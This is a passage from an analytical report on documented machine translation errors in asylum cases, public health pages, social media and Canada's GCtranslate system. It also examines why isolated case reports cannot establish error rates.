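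The OECD's *AI Translation Errors Jeopardize US Asylum Cases* (2023), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists wrongful denials and prolonged detention among the consequences. Its summary is AI-generated and repeats the same three types of error, so it should not count as a second confirmation. Koren's group works directly with the documents and is well placed to find errors, though it also has an interest in arguing for human translators. Its list of errors doesn't identify the programs or show whether they were neural.

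### Health advice, subtitles and social media

In early 2021 the Virginia Department of Health relied on Google Translate for the Spanish version of its website. Google Translate turned a statement that the COVID-19 vaccine was not required into one that it was not necessary. The Spanish *necesaria* can mean either "required" or "needed", but most readers would take it as "needed" in advice about a vaccine. It is not known how many people decided against vaccination because of the page.

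In July 2025, Meta apologized for an automatic translation that wrongly reported the death of Siddaramaiah, the chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka. The original post, in Kannada, was his message mourning an actress. The error was easy to verify because Siddaramaiah complained about it publicly.

In February 2025, subtitles that Japan's public broadcaster, NHK, produced using Google Translate replaced the Japanese name of the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with the Chinese name, Diaoyu, as rpstranslations also recounts. NHK then ended the service. An adequacy rater might have accepted the translation because both names refer to the same islands, but for a Japanese public broadcaster the choice of name is a political position.

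In September 2026, *Trust tech translation?* (Holderness, 2026) reported a complaint about Facebook's English translation of a post by the BBC's Welsh-language news service. The post was about two farmers who had sheared sheep for 24 hours to raise money for charity, but the English version described an "ethnic harvesting challenge" in memory of "two of the victims". The Welsh title has *her gneifio eithriadol*, an exceptional shearing challenge, so "ethnic" seems to be a mistranslation of "exceptional". Holderness, who writes for a journalists' union, asked for a Welsh speaker to confirm the complaint. The error did no known harm. Most English readers would have noticed that something was wrong, but would not have known what the farmers had done.

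### Canada's GCtranslate

Canada has the most ambitious public system. Its federal government works in English and French, and the government's Translation Bureau has used nearly every kind of machine translation. According to *The GCtranslate Prototype, by Public Services and Procurement Canada* (2026), a video from CSPS, the government's training school, the bureau introduced automated translation of weather alerts in about 1977, a statistical tool for public servants in 2016 and neural translation for its own translators in 2017. It began testing large language models in 2025. Zepporah Toh, a senior director on the GCtranslate project, says in the video that generative AI is now in use.

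Reevely and Hemmadi (2025), in *Ottawa rushes to build its own AI translator*, report the bureau's reasons for building GCtranslate from a December 2024 bureau presentation they obtained through an access-to-information request. Federal demand for the bureau's services had fallen by 17 percent in 2023–24, although the government was producing more text. Public servants were pasting documents into free online translators, some of which stored the data outside Canada. GCtranslate would keep data in the country and use the government's own terminology.

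The presentation also contained examples of bad machine translation. On a sign at what looked like a security checkpoint, an instruction to put keys and phones "in a bin" was translated into French using *poubelle*, a garbage can. On a sign for cyclists, "single file" became *un seul fichier*, a single file of documents. These examples are older than GCtranslate, so they are not evidence about its quality. The bureau repeated the "bin" example as a general warning in Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GCtranslate*, a set of slides for new users.

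The department launched an early version for its own staff in June 2025 and extended the trial to other departments that September. The tool translated more than 60 million words in its first three months, according to NationalTalk's *GCtranslate*. The total had passed 300 million by 18 June 2026, according to the Government of Canada's news release of that date, *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service*. The wider roll-out started on 30 April and will continue department by department until March 2027.

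The project moved fast by government standards, and Toh recalls that the team "did not have the time" to go through all the usual approval steps and documents. Those steps concerned project management, and Toh doesn't say that anyone skipped tests of translation quality. According to the Government of Canada, the bureau's translators assess the results, and the model will be retrained periodically on text that professionals have selected.

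Parks Canada's *Discover GCtranslate* (2026), a message to staff, warns that the tool "may generate errors or inaccuracies". Its slides ask users to consider whether an error could endanger health or safety, lead to legal proceedings or break the Official Languages Act. They list emails between colleagues and minutes of internal meetings as suitable for the tool, but warn that errors could have serious consequences in laws, health advisories, contracts and anything for public release. The Government of Canada's *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate* makes the tool the default for routine internal translation. A professional translator must review anything with a high impact, such as public-facing text, much as the US rule requires for critical hospital documents. The notice strongly recommends a review of other texts but doesn't require one.

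This policy fits the evidence on readers fairly well, since it reserves professional translators for the texts in which an unnoticed error would do the most harm. Its weakness is that an official who writes in English has to decide whether a text needs a translator, and even an internal email can contain a safety instruction. User satisfaction is above 90 percent, according to the slides, but someone who cannot judge the French may be satisfied with a wrong translation.

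### The errors reported in November 2026

On 3 November 2026 the technology site MobileSyrup reported that GCtranslate had made a great many errors in its first six months (MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026)), a period that matches the time since the wider roll-out began. The government had warned its own staff that the tool makes errors, so that is not in dispute. The important questions are how many errors there were, how serious they were and whether anyone acted on them.

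Many errors would be unsurprising at this volume. If GCtranslate made only one error in every 10,000 words, 300 million words would contain 30,000 errors. At the median rate that Intento reported for language models, the severity-weighted total would be about 9 million. A journalist could therefore find many mistakes whether the system was excellent or poor. To determine which it was, translators would have to check a random sample of its output, record the severity of each error, and do the same for texts that the bureau translated by hand.

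Antoine Hersberger, a vice-president of the union unit that represents the translators, told Reevely and Hemmadi in 2025 that clients who switch to AI tools usually return within months, after finding "massive mistakes or omissions". The article gives no example of an omission, and Hersberger was talking about AI tools in general, shortly before the GCtranslate trial began.

The Office of the Registrar of the Supreme Court of Canada tried machine translation on several decisions and found errors and inconsistencies, according to National Magazine. Because this was a trial, the office could find the problems before any reader relied on the translations.

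### The 339 Translation Bureau posts

GCtranslate's errors have become part of an argument about jobs. The translation bureau plans to shrink by 339 employees between 2025 and 2030, according to the Canadian Press story *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). That is about a quarter of the 1,300 people it employed in 2025. The figure comes from a government summary of the bureau's business plan. The summary attributes the reduction to "an overall drop" in demand for traditional translation, and mentions departments' use of free internet tools and their spending on their own AI translators.

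The Canadian Association of Professional Employees condemned the plan. It said that more than 90 percent of federal translation is from English into French, so French speakers suffer when quality declines. Rebei (2026) reported in *« Le français en paye le prix »* that three unions held a joint press conference on Parliament Hill on 20 October 2026 with members of the Bloc Québécois and the New Democratic Party. The unions were about to begin collective bargaining.

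The department replied that nobody would be laid off. Its spokesperson, Mario Morneau, said that the bureau would reach the number through retirements and resignations, including those of administrators and managers as well as translators, and that the final figure could change with demand. Another spokesperson, Michèle LaRose, had told Capital Current that GCtranslate was meant to complement translators and let them concentrate on "complex, high-value government content".

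The job plan is weak evidence about GCtranslate's accuracy, because the bureau drew it up before the government-wide release and based it on falling demand. But it matters for catching errors, because the policy relies on professionals to review high-impact translations. Hersberger said that requests to review AI output were already adding to their work. If the bureau loses a quarter of its staff while these requests increase, each reviewer will have less time per text, and post-editors already miss many changes of meaning.

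### What kinds of error the cases involve

The table covers the cases whose source and output are at least roughly known. It leaves out the November report on GCtranslate and Koren's general list.

| Case | Change in meaning | Type of error | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Bank arrest, 2017 | "Good morning" became "attack them" | Invented content or a misread word | Probably neural |
| Kansas search, 2017 | "Search" became "look for" | Wrong word choice | Neural |
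| Pennsylvania search, 2018 | Answers missing or garbled | Omission and obvious nonsense | Neural, after speech recognition |
| Afghan asylum claim, 2020 | "I" became "we" | Wrong word choice | Unknown |
| Virginia health page, 2021 | "Not required" became "not necessary" | Wrong word choice | Neural |
| NHK subtitles, 2025 | Japanese place name became the Chinese one | Wrong word choice | Neural |
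| Kannada post, 2025 | The mourner became the dead person | Swapped roles | Neural |
| Welsh post, 2026 | "Exceptional" became "ethnic" | Wrong word choice, perhaps with invented "victims" | Probably neural |

Wrong word choice is the most common type of error in these cases, and none clearly reverses the meaning by losing a negation. The only omissions are in the Pennsylvania case, where the trooper could tell that long answers had produced no English. Deployed systems may drop a "not" or a clause more often than these cases suggest, because most neural omissions in the Dutch comparison left no trace in the output. Newspapers are least likely to report errors of that kind, whereas the 2018 prophecies became famous because they were so strange.

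### Why case reports give no error rate

Calculating an error rate requires a count of all translations as well as the bad ones. Google Translate alone handles about a trillion words a month, according to *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026), or 50 billion sentences at 20 words each. If only one sentence in a billion led to serious harm, that would be 50 cases a month, far more than the press reports. The handful of known cases is therefore compatible with an extremely low rate of harm, but also with a much higher rate, with most cases going unseen.

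The count of bad translations is incomplete because an error becomes known only if someone suspects the translation, has access to the source, understands both languages and has a reason to make the matter public. The two searches reached court because the troopers found something and the defendants had lawyers. A driver who misunderstood the same question and let an officer search an empty trunk would have had no reason to complain. A patient who keeps taking a medicine after a mistranslated warning may become ill without anyone connecting the illness to the leaflet.

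Errors are also more likely to be discovered in some languages than in others. French speakers in Canada number in the millions and have a law that guarantees them equal service and a union that collects mistakes, while a Kanuri speaker who receives an invented sentence about COVID-19 has none of these advantages. Reported errors could therefore be most numerous in languages where machine translation is already fairly good.

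Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Suppose an older system makes 1,000 harmful errors a year and people notice 30 percent of them, while a more fluent system makes 400 and people notice 5 percent. Noticed errors fall by 93 percent, from 300 to 20, although harmful errors fall by only 60 percent. If ten times as many people then use the new system, noticed errors rise to 200 without any change in its quality.
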